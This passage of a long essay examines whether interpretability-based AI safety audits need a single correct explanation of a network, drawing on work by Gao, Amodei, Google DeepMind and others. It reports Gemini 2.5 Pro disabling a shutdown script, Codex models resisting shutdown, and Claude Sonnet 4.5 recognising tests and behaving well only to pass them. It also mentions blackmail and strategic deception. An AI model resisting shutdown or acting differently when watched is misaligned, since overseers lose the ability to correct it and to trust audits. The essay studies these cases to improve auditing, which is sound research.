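Olah hopes that researchers will eventually be able to make safety claims like "a model will never lie". Such a claim must hold even in the worst case, on any input, whereas machine learning normally measures average performance on expected inputs. He suggests that researchers might be able to check a model one feature at a time if they had a complete list of its features, the concepts it represents internally. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative. Such a list also seems far off. Anthropic found more than 30 million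 features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

If researchers did achieve completeness, they might have much less need for uniqueness. Two explanations that correctly predict the model's output on every possible input must agree about whether the model ever makes a false statement, even if they disagree about how it produces one. Explanations that researchers have checked on only some inputs could still predict different behaviour on the rest. But even explanations that are correct about every output could disagree about whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake, because that depends on what the model internally represents as true.

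The main objection in the comments on Gao's post is that no human could achieve this kind of completeness. The commenter first considers the aim for someone to understand an AI system well enough to answer any question about it, and argues that this is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems inherit much of that detail, and a human mind can't hold it all.

Even if the person took a long time over each question and studied only the relevant parts, she could be certain of the answer only by showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires knowledge of the whole. She might settle for an answer that is not certain but is much more reliable than pragmatic methods can provide. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this but now thinks that self-repair and negative heads (which push against the answer that the rest of the network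 promotes) make it hard in practice. The commenter also sees little reason to call such a modest aim "ambitious" when it sounds like pragmatic interpretability.

This objection applies at least as strongly to a demand for full uniqueness. A researcher would have to search the whole network to show that no rival explanation exists. Ruling out one specified danger is more manageable, although hidden structure could still make that conclusion wrong.

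Gao's only reply in the thread was that the post was a personal opinion and might not represent the views of OpenAI's interpretability team. But Gao partly anticipates the objection in the post, conceding that full understanding might be impossible and defending the research as a big bet with a big payoff. The commenter likes most of the research Gao describes and thinks much of it is more likely to apply to very different future systems. The two disagree mainly about whether full understanding is a sensible goal to announce.

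The objection mostly doesn't apply to Amodei's essay, because he sets a lower standard for interpretability. He describes an "MRI for AI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, but the standard he sets is a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Anthropic's stated goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and Amodei says that progress "is not an all-or-nothing matter". A scan could meet this standard by reliably distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones, even if each model still had several explanations.

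Gao also proposes ways to measure progress without a precise definition of full understanding. One is to replace a network's internal values with values simulated from a human-readable explanation and see whether performance drops. Another is to show that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour using causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace internal values in ways that should make no difference if their explanation is right, then check whether performance drops.

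Neither measure tests whether a second explanation would do equally well, but requiring that a circuit be necessary rules out some alternatives. If the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the circuit, the rest of the network can't contain a backup that takes over. The main heads for the name task in GPT-2 small would fail this requirement, but a circuit that included their backups might pass. Even then, researchers could disagree about which algorithm the circuit carries out.

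These standards are mostly aspirations for now. Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures anyone can devise. An auditor who insisted on those measures would therefore have to reject every available explanation. Researchers have to use weaker measures, and they have made progress on them, including much simpler circuits in models that Gao's team trained to have few connections.

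### Claiming to have found the network's algorithm

Some researchers may want to claim that their algorithm both predicts what a network does and is the algorithm the network actually runs. This is a form of scientific realism, the view that a good theory describes what is really there as well as predicting observations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, and it calls identifiability "the empirical precondition for realist claims". If an incompatible algorithm has passed all the same tests, those tests give no reason to say that the first is the real one.

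This is the most direct argument for uniqueness, and it applies to any claim about which algorithm a network runs. The paper's title refers to a 2009 study that gives a reason to take the argument seriously. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis identified brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

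The paper repeats the exercise on a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's internal values correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe trained on those values predicts this with some success. The paper acknowledges that a standard correction for running many tests should remove the correlations, but it also cites other work in which more sophisticated methods, including circuit discovery, produced plausible explanations of random networks.

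A realist could respond by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and accepting only explanations that fit the trained network much better than the copy. This would guard against finding an algorithm where there is none, but it would not help her choose between two algorithms that both fit the trained network well.

An auditor could also get a unique answer by considering fewer candidates. If she admits only two explanations and one fails, the other is unique by definition. The paper allows researchers to limit the candidates but says they should report the restriction so that readers can treat the short list as an assumption rather than a finding. The same caution applies to the argument about scheming, because ruling out one specific account of how a model might scheme does not rule out the accounts the auditor never listed.

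*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that a neural network has no single correct explanation, because the right kind of description depends on what people want to use it for. The paper therefore does not endorse realism, but it holds that once people have chosen which questions to answer and which explanations to allow, there is an objective fact about which explanation fits best. If several fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them.

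Two explanations of a neural network may be less interchangeable than two formulations of a physical theory. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. An engineer can safely use either without deciding which is true, and this gives some support to the view that safety assurance doesn't need a unique explanation. But two explanations of a network may have agreed only on the tests that somebody ran.

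Whether assurance needs a realist claim therefore depends on what the auditor wants to say. The first auditor could report that her group of components predicts when the coding assistant will miss a security flaw, and the second auditor's explanation would be compatible with her report. But if she says that the assistant misses flaws because the files are long, and not because it is taking advantage of the lack of human review, she is making a claim about the actual cause. The second auditor's explanation contradicts that claim, and the first auditor so far has no evidence against that explanation.

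## The case that predictive descriptions are enough

The first auditor gives a predictive description when she makes only the more modest claim that her group of components predicts when the coding assistant will miss a security flaw. People who think such descriptions are enough mostly favour pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by measured success on safety-relevant tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, sets out this position at length. It argues against requiring near-complete understanding rather than against requiring a unique explanation. But two incompatible explanations can both meet the standard it proposes instead, which is success on a task.

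### Why the Google DeepMind team changed direction

The team had previously tried to reverse-engineer whole networks, but stopped partly because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Self-repair makes it hard to get clear results from interventions. Most methods also examine a single pass through a network, whereas current models write out long chains of reasoning, use outside tools and pick each word partly at random. Meanwhile, models had become more interesting to study because some now show signs of scheming or of recognising tests, which researchers can examine directly.

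The team also learned from sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. These rewrite a network's internal values as a combination of a few features, each of which researchers hope will mean something to a person. The team judged them by how closely the features reproduced the original values and how few features this took. The scores improved, but it was unclear what a better score would let a researcher do.

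Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal record of which people and places a model has stored facts about. They could help the first auditor in the same way if she has never considered human review.

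The Google DeepMind team suspects that a network has some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics. It thinks interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the legible part. In a companion piece, the team says that interpretability is good at giving qualitative insight but weak at giving complete or precise explanations, so it chooses goals that don't require high-confidence explanations. It would gather evidence about a single suspicious action, such as whether the model was scheming or confused, rather than try to prove that the model is aligned.

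That goal is much easier to reach, but a safety case may need more, because good evidence that one bad action was an honest mistake is not evidence about the next one.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

A proxy task is an objective task that gives feedback from experiments and tracks progress towards a larger goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince a researcher that they were closer to the goal.

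Proxy tasks can also test explanations. For example, earlier work by some of the team claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, which researchers can test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls for predictions about behaviour rather than about interpretability concepts. Finding that steering a model with a vector increases blackmail is better evidence than observing that a feature seems to represent awareness of being tested.

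A failed prediction on a proxy task counts against an explanation, but a successful one supports every explanation that made the same prediction. A proxy task therefore rules out rival explanations only if someone designs it so that they predict different results.

The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority. The model then complied every time, and the team did not investigate further. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with that instruction, so the team's explanation may not apply to other models.

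### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 example

In the main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a pattern of internal values that researchers add to a network or subtract from it to strengthen or weaken a tendency. The best vector came from comparing the network's values on just one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. When the team subtracted the vector to make Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Nobody had a detailed account of how the model recognises a test, but the Google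 DeepMind team concludes that partial understanding was enough.

A footnote to the post raises another possibility. Perhaps Sonnet 4.5 would never have misbehaved, and the vector contained some concept related to misalignment that caused the bad behaviour. The Google DeepMind team doubts this but calls it an important confounder to check. Both explanations predict that subtracting the vector will raise the rate of bad behaviour, but they make different predictions about real use, which the audit was meant to assess. The post also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from talking about being tested without making it resort to blackmail, so removing the visible signs of awareness did not by itself determine how the model would behave.

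Researchers could help to separate the two explanations by subtracting the vector in situations that the model already takes to be real. The model's behaviour should hardly change if the vector affects only awareness of tests, but it should get worse if subtracting the vector introduces misalignment. The example is good evidence that auditors can uncover a problem without deep understanding, though they would still have to rule out misalignment introduced by the subtraction before reporting 8% as the model's true rate.

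### Explanations as answers to a purpose

The pragmatic position also has a philosophical basis that doesn't depend on the field's progress. Explanatory pluralism is the view that one system can have several legitimate explanations because people want different things from them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view and cites several philosophers in support, including Bas van Fraassen, who argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science aims for theories that are right about what people can observe, and that a scientist can accept a theory without believing the rest of it. The paper also cites Angela Potochnik's *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) for the claim that the right description depends on its purpose. For example, forecasting a network's behaviour on new inputs requires a different description from changing that behaviour.

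The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, mentioned earlier, show how rivals can predict the same things. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point. The Lagrangian account considers whole paths through time. It assigns each path a number by adding up

½m(speed)² − ½kx²

over every moment, and holds that the weight follows a path for which tiny changes leave that number essentially unchanged. The Hamiltonian account considers one moment at a time. It gives the weight a position and a momentum p and describes how each changes:

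rate of change of x = p/m

rate of change of p = −kx

The two accounts sound very different, but both imply that mass times acceleration equals −kx, so they predict exactly the same motion.

Physicists can prove this agreement for a whole class of systems, including ones nobody has measured, but there is no similar proof for two explanations of a language model.

Pluralism also allows different explanations for different questions, but not conflicting answers to the same question. Both auditors want to know whether the coding assistant will report flaws in short files that nobody will review. If their explanations imply different answers, at most one answer is right, whatever the auditors' purposes.

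### Dormant pathways

The main objection to the pragmatic position is that an explanation can pass predictive tests, and even interventions, and still be wrong about the network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. (The third author is the same Neel Nanda who later argued for pragmatism.)

Their example involves swapping a direction, which is a weighted mixture of neurons, rather than a whole neuron or layer. The swap changes how much of the mixture is present and leaves everything else alone. If h is the list of a layer's values, v is the direction (scaled to length 1), and p and p′ are the amounts of v in the original run and in the run that supplies the new value, then

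new values = h + (p′ − p)v

Consider a tiny network that copies its input x to its output through three neurons:

neurons = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × (second neuron) + (third neuron)

The first neuron is causally disconnected, because it records the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0, although changing its value would change the output. Only the third passes information from the input to the output.

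Suppose a researcher claims that an equal mixture of the first two neurons carries the input. She runs the network on 1, which gives the values (1, 0, 1), and on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). The average of the first two neurons is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second. To swap the mixture, she adds 2 to each of those neurons in the first run and gets (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The swap works for every pair of inputs, so her claim has an IIA of 1. But in normal operation, neither of her two neurons affects the output. Only the disconnected one varies with the input, and the swap transfers part of that variation to the dormant one.

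Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. Some attention heads write a signal about which of the two names came first, and later heads use it. A block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8 lies between these heads, and earlier work had found it unimportant for the task. The neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in this space are causally disconnected and could contribute to an illusion.

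The researchers used a standard method, distributed alignment search, to find a direction in this block that would make the model behave as if the names had changed places. They did the same for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The table shows how much each swap reduced, on average, the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name.

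| Where the swap takes place | Swap everything | Swap the direction found | Swap only the part later components read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block of neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects, as they should if the direction carries the signal. In the block of neurons, the effect mostly disappears when the researchers remove the disconnected part of the direction. When they swap the whole block, the model's confidence in the right name rises slightly. The illusion also persisted in sentences with new names, objects, places and wording.

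The direction in the block would have failed a strict swap test, because swapping it changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argue that 46.7% is still a lot for one component, since models usually spread a job across several. Their second experiment, on the larger GPT-2 XL, is more troubling. They found directions that changed the model's answers to factual questions, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but swapping the entire block that contained the direction had a negligible effect.

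A pragmatist might accept the swap because it has the effect she wanted, but whether that is enough depends on the purpose. ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, can overwrite a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it, and Makelov and colleagues suggest that it does so through a dormant pathway. Such an edit can change the model's answer, but the old fact may remain elsewhere in the network. Other researchers have found that an edit often fails to change the model's answers to logically related questions. If the aim were to remove dangerous knowledge, wrongly believing that the edit had removed it could do real harm, and a test that only repeated the original question would not reveal the mistake.

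### The dispute over what counts as an illusion

In 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, published a reply disputing the "interpretability illusion" arguments. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists this reply among the counterarguments to such critiques.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between disconnected, dormant and working directions in the three-neuron network is artificial, which makes the dispute hard to settle. The same three values can be described using different axes without changing the function the network computes. With a suitable choice of axes, the supposedly illusory direction becomes the working one, and the other two become a disconnected and dormant pair.

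Makelov and colleagues believe that the distinction is real in a language model, because the change of axes would have to mix values from different components, such as the block of neurons and the residual stream. But another reading of those results is that the block contains two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out, so swapping one of them upsets the balance. They call this view equivalent to their own, but find it implausible that so many blocks would contain such pairs of real signals. Calling the effect an "illusion" therefore depends partly on a judgement about what networks are likely to do, as well as on the interventions.

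### Aligning any network with any algorithm

A direction is a simple way to describe where a network stores a step of an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues examined what happens when researchers allow more complicated descriptions. They studied alignment maps, which are reversible functions that translate a layer's values into new variables, with a separate group of variables for each step of the proposed algorithm. A researcher applies the map, swaps the values of the variables for one step, reverses the map and runs the rest of the network. If the map is linear, each step corresponds to one or more directions. Most studies use a linear map, but the definition of a correct match between network and algorithm doesn't require one.

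Sutter and colleagues proved that, without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list that one could in principle count through, as strings of text do.
- Every layer has different values for different inputs, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some set of values would produce each possible output.
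- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption holds almost surely for a newly initialised transformer, the usual design for language models, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

Roughly, the theorem works because a layer's values identify the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore look up the result of each step of the algorithm for that input and store it in the new variables. After a swap, the map can translate those variables back into layer values that make the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm requires. This means the map itself can carry out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't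 guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

They therefore tried to learn such maps. They started with a small network trained to judge whether the items in two pairs were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, two of the three candidate algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the third layer, which might suggest that the network carries out the algorithms' steps in its early layers. With non-linear maps, the same two algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer pointed to particular layers. The most complex maps even reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 80% on untrained networks.

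However, the remaining algorithm, which begins by copying the first item, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, no better than chance. Sutter and colleagues think that their maps were not powerful enough. If so, matching every algorithm is much harder in practice than the theorem might suggest.

The experiments on the name task used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate step, recording the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained models of every size, although an untrained model cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex map matched the algorithm to the model almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to this accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

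A pragmatist has a good reply to the results on untrained models. A predictive description has to forecast a model's ordinary behaviour as well as its behaviour under interventions. The algorithm gives the right name and an untrained model usually doesn't, so the algorithm describes that model badly, however well it predicts the results of swaps. This reply doesn't help with a trained model that already gives the right answers, because several algorithms could predict its ordinary behaviour, and a flexible enough map could make each of them pass the swap test as well.

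### Random networks as a control

Researchers can detect some of these failures by running their analysis again on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The researcher makes B randomised copies of the network, analyses each in the same way as the original and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the original) / (B + 1)

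A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 copies the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper's randomised-BERT demonstration, described earlier, partly reflected a failure to correct for running many tests. A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers used 1,000 sentences to train probes to predict whether film reviews were positive, on each layer of the ordinary, pretrained BERT and of 100 randomised copies. Probes on every pretrained layer did much better than guessing. Their advantage over probes on the random copies grew in the later layers but was not statistically significant at any layer.

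BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. A random network passes on much of the information in its input, and words like "dreadful" identify a bad review before the network has computed anything. Similarly, probes for parts of speech do better on BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers, because a word alone often indicates its part of speech.

In a third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the internal values of a Pythia model. The model's initial representations of the words accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. This gap, clear by the last few layers, is the best evidence that the model itself computes something about geography.

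Whether a pragmatist needs to compare her results with those from a random network depends on what she claims. If she only wants to sort reviews, she can use a probe that also works on a random network, because its answers are right wherever the information came from. If she claims that the model is aware of something, or that a method succeeded because it used the model's computation, an equal score on a random network undermines that claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the aim of being useful but warns that practical benchmarks can also produce false discoveries unless they come with a control and an estimate of uncertainty.

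### What the pragmatist's checks can catch

Pragmatists can also test an explanation on examples unlike those they used to find it, or restrict the kinds of maps they allow. These checks give different results for the illusory direction in GPT-2 small and the non-linear maps in the Pythia models.

| Check | Direction found by Makelov and colleagues | Non-linear maps found by Sutter and colleagues |
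|---|---|---|
| Test on new names | Still works | Fails |
| Search again with random weights | A direction with a stronger effect exists | IIA reaches 100% |
| Allow only linear maps | Still works, because a direction is linear | The perfect match with untrained models disappears |

The non-linear maps worked well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on new names, because they had learned something specific to the names in training. The value of a held-out test therefore depends on how much its examples differ from the training examples.

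Tests with random weights reveal both failures. For the direction, Makelov and colleagues randomised only the block of neurons under study and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that training put anything there. But as noted earlier, a random-network control can remove false discoveries and still leave rival explanations.

Restricting which maps are allowed can rule out rival explanations, but only if the restriction is justified. Sutter and colleagues say their results make them lean towards linear maps, because these maps worked better as the model's own ability improved. They admit they cannot formalise this intuition, and they cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. An auditor who allows only linear maps could therefore miss a dangerous mechanism that relies on non-linear storage. Sutter and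 colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear storage.

For the direction in GPT-2 small, the most informative checks were two more specific ones, swapping the whole block and removing the disconnected part of the direction. Both revealed the problem without anyone having to know the complete mechanism. This somewhat favours the pragmatists, although the researchers knew which checks to run because they understood how the illusion could arise.

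### Proxy tasks that drift from their goals

Even if a description passes all these checks, the proxy task may be a poor substitute for the real goal. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* applies this to its own approach. A lie detector that only detects text like "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and fail completely on a model that deceives strategically.

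The team recommends that researchers keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, test on different kinds of data, and change the proxy when it stops tracking the goal. Where no good proxy exists yet, the team usually advises waiting. For example, it thinks deception is an extremely important problem in models that reason in vectors rather than words, but it doesn't think researchers know enough about what such models will look like to study it productively.

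This advice is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing the divergence. The team says that researchers can rarely study their real goal directly, because it usually concerns future models that will differ in important ways from current ones. If a lie detector works on every lie that researchers know about, its score doesn't show whether it will catch a kind of lie they have never seen. Gao's argument for finding out why a method works is strongest here, because a researcher who knew that the detector responds only to explicit admissions could predict its failure before it happened.

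But she could make that prediction without a unique explanation of the whole detector. She would need to know only one fact about what it responds to, which she could discover by testing it on lies without admissions. The team is also willing to use complex methods, including ambitious reverse-engineering, when they do better on a task that matters. It rejects the idea that an explanation deserves more trust simply because it came from inside the network. In the team's experience, both internal and behavioural evidence can mislead.

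## When rival explanations give different answers to a safety question

Suppose an analyst wants to predict a number y from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, by giving each a weight:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In all her data the two measurements happen to be equal, and y is always twice their shared value. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly, such as 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3, so she has infinitely many rival explanations.

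Some forecasts are the same whichever pair she picks. When both measurements are 1, every pair gives a forecast of 2. But when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the forecast equals w₁, which could be any number. Since w₂ = 2 − w₁, the forecast for a new case is

forecast = 2x₂ + w₁(x₁ − x₂)

The unknown weight matters unless the measurements are equal. More data of the same kind would not help her.

The two auditors of the coding assistant have the same problem, with file length in place of x₁ and lack of review in place of x₂. When nobody will review a file, both explanations predict missed flaws if it is long, but their predictions may differ if it is short.

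### Estimable functions and partial identification

Statisticians call a weighted sum of the unknown parameters estimable if some calculation on such data gets it right on average, whatever the true parameters are. An estimable quantity takes the same value in every solution that fits the data best, as *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) notes. Here w₁ + w₂ is estimable but w₁ is not. *Projection matrices and the sweep operator* (2024) calls estimable quantities the only meaningful ones.

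In a linear model, estimability depends on which inputs the analyst observed, not on the outputs. She could therefore have known before measuring any value of y that her data would not determine the answer for the case (1, 0). Adding predictors to the model would not have changed this.

Her software may still give a forecast for that case. A common tie-breaking rule picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are 1 and 1, so the forecast is 1. That number comes from the rule rather than the data.

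*Double Descent* (2024) applies the idea to forecasts. The data determine the forecast for a new case if that case is a weighted combination of cases already observed. The paper considers this a reasonable requirement for ordinary regressions but too restrictive for models with more parameters than observations, which have to make some forecasts that the data do not determine. Explaining a neural network is probably closer to the second situation, because there are many candidate explanations and comparatively few tests.

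Partial identification, which the economist Charles Manski began to develop in 1989, is a way of working with data that leave a question open. The researcher first finds every value consistent with the data, then adds assumptions and reports how much each one narrows the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) argues that even partial information can be useful, and that conclusions based on weaker assumptions are more credible.

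If the analyst assumes that neither weight is negative, her forecast for (1, 0) must lie between 0 and 2. Suppose y measures a hazard. She can call this case safe without knowing the weights if the hazard is serious only above 3, but not if it is serious above 1.

### Explanations as answers to questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations of neural networks in much the same way. In its framework, the questions in the regression are the observed cases, the allowed explanations are pairs of weights, and the error is the gap between forecast and outcome. Many pairs have no error, so the task is not identifiable. For a network, the paper calls the questions causal queries, which can be about ordinary behaviour or the result of an intervention.

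These three choices are implicit in common interpretability methods. A researcher who trains a probe usually allows only simple classifiers, examines only the undisturbed network and counts wrong classifications. A researcher who looks for a circuit allows subsets of the network, tests what happens when everything outside the subset is removed and measures how far the output shifts. Neither method necessarily tests what the auditor needs to know. If she wants to know what the model will do once someone disables a component, she can't learn that from a good score on a method that didn't test it.

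The framework also distinguishes rival explanations from two problems that look similar. In the first, an analyst has too little data to estimate each explanation's error accurately, which more data would fix. In the second, every allowed explanation fits badly, so she needs a wider class of explanations. True rivals would have equally low error even if she could ask every question in the distribution an unlimited number of times, though questions from outside the distribution might separate them.

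Suppose some allowed explanation answers every question correctly. Adding questions can then reduce the number of explanations with a perfect record but never increase it. An auditor therefore can't make an explanation identifiable by asking the network fewer questions.

### Why underspecification and overdetermination need different remedies

Underspecification and overdetermination both leave several explanations possible. According to the paper, underspecification mainly affects methods that look for patterns in a network's values, such as probes, while overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene on the network.

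The paper's main remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer explanations, for example by limiting how complex a probe can be. Its main remedy for overdetermination is to ask richer questions, usually through more targeted interventions. Allowing fewer explanations can do harm in cases of overdetermination. If a network contains two pathways and the researcher allows only explanations with one, she may get a simple but false answer.

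The first remedy also needs care when safety is at stake. If the analyst allowed only equal weights, her forecast for (1, 0) would be exactly 1, but it would be only as good as her reason for thinking the weights are equal. A single observation at (1, 0) would give the answer without that assumption. Similarly, the two auditors would learn more by testing short files that nobody will review than by agreeing to prefer the simpler explanation.

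### A network with two pathways

The paper's worked example is the small network described earlier. Its two neurons, A and B, each copy the input X, which is either 0 or 1, and its output Y is 1 if either neuron is on. The four candidate circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit.

The standard test runs each circuit with every neuron outside it set to 0. {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the network's output perfectly. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1.

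Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works, but here that leaves both {A} and {B}. Swapping the two neurons' names leaves the network unchanged, so any preference that treats the neurons alike must rank the two circuits equally. Worse, choosing the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B}, the only circuit that passes the next test.

That test sets one neuron at a time to a chosen value. A neuron outside a circuit stays at 0 when the circuit runs, so the circuit predicts that setting that neuron will have no effect. The table compares the network's output with each circuit's prediction.

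| Intervention | Input X | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each intervention on a single neuron rules out either {A} or {B}, and only {A, B} is right every time. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 gives A the value it would have had on the other input, so this intervention is one of the swaps that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts. IIA would therefore have distinguished between these candidates.

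The paper doesn't apply the example to safety, but suppose an output of 1 means that the model reveals a password. An auditor who has run only the standard test and settled on {A} will expect disabling A to stop the leak. When she disables A, B is still on, and the model still reveals the password. If she doesn't check, she may report that the problem is fixed.

She would have been right if the question had been whether disabling both neurons would stop the leak. All three circuits that passed the standard test predict that it will, and it does. The evidence from that one test was enough to answer this question, but not to determine what would happen if she disabled only A.

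*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a similar effect in GPT-2, again on the name task. Three connections form a chain from the input through one attention head to the output. With only these three connections, the model gave the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Someone who tested the connections only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

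Two complete pathways would not explain this result. If the chain were one of them, cutting one link would have disabled it, and cutting a second should have made no further difference. Accuracy also fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model tended to prefer the wrong name. Redundancy in a real model can be harder to reason about than two copies of one signal.

Neuroscientists have distinguished between rival explanations by intervening on several parts of the brain at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of mice preparing to move, in which neurons on both sides of the brain held the plan. The plan could have depended on one side alone, on two redundant sides, or on each side supporting the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they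 silenced both, activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. The comparison pointed to two partly redundant sides, each able to restore the other.

### When agreement among rivals is enough

The regression and the network with two pathways both suggest a standard for safety claims. A safety conclusion is secure without a unique explanation if every explanation that survives the tests implies the same answer to the safety question. At least one of those explanations must be right about that question, because only then does their agreement guarantee that the answer is correct.

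Having only one explanation left is a special case of the remaining explanations agreeing, so a secure conclusion does not require it. Nor is it sufficient, because if the auditor started with a poor list of candidates, the only one left may still give the wrong answer.

A record of correct predictions isn't enough either, because a rival explanation with the same record may predict something worse. This matters less when the auditor can test her question directly. If she wants to know whether disabling A stops the leak, she can disable A and check, so she hardly needs an explanation. For questions she can't test, such as how the model will behave in use next year, she needs an explanation and also needs to know whether its rivals agree.

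By this standard, many conflicts between explanations don't matter for safety. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as conflicting even when no decision depends on the difference. For example, their many readings of the XOR network all agree on its outputs, so a safety question about those outputs wouldn't require choosing between them.

In other cases, the rival explanations cover the same components but differ on exactly what the auditor wants to know. Hu and colleagues point out that an intervention can show that a component matters and still be consistent with several accounts of what it does. For example, the 12 neurons that Yavuz set to zero in a small model, described earlier, might carry the answer to a question about a capital city, or they might supply a steady signal that the model needs for any question of this kind. Both accounts predict that setting the neurons to zero will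 weaken the right answer.

The usual checks did not distinguish between these accounts. Random neurons had no effect, as expected under both. The effect held when Yavuz rephrased the questions, and the same neurons weakened the answers to ten new questions by 24%. The evidence for the steady signal comes from the swaps described earlier and from the neurons' values, which barely changed between questions. The difference matters to an auditor who wants to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, because interrupting a general signal could stop the model from answering while leaving the knowledge in place.

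When the remaining explanations disagree, the auditor can report the range of their answers and plan for the worst one. Suppose the rival explanations of the coding assistant predict that it will miss between 0.1% and 4% of security flaws. The disagreement doesn't matter if its users can tolerate 5%. But if they can tolerate only 1%, she has to find evidence against the explanations that predict a higher rate, or she can't call the assistant safe.

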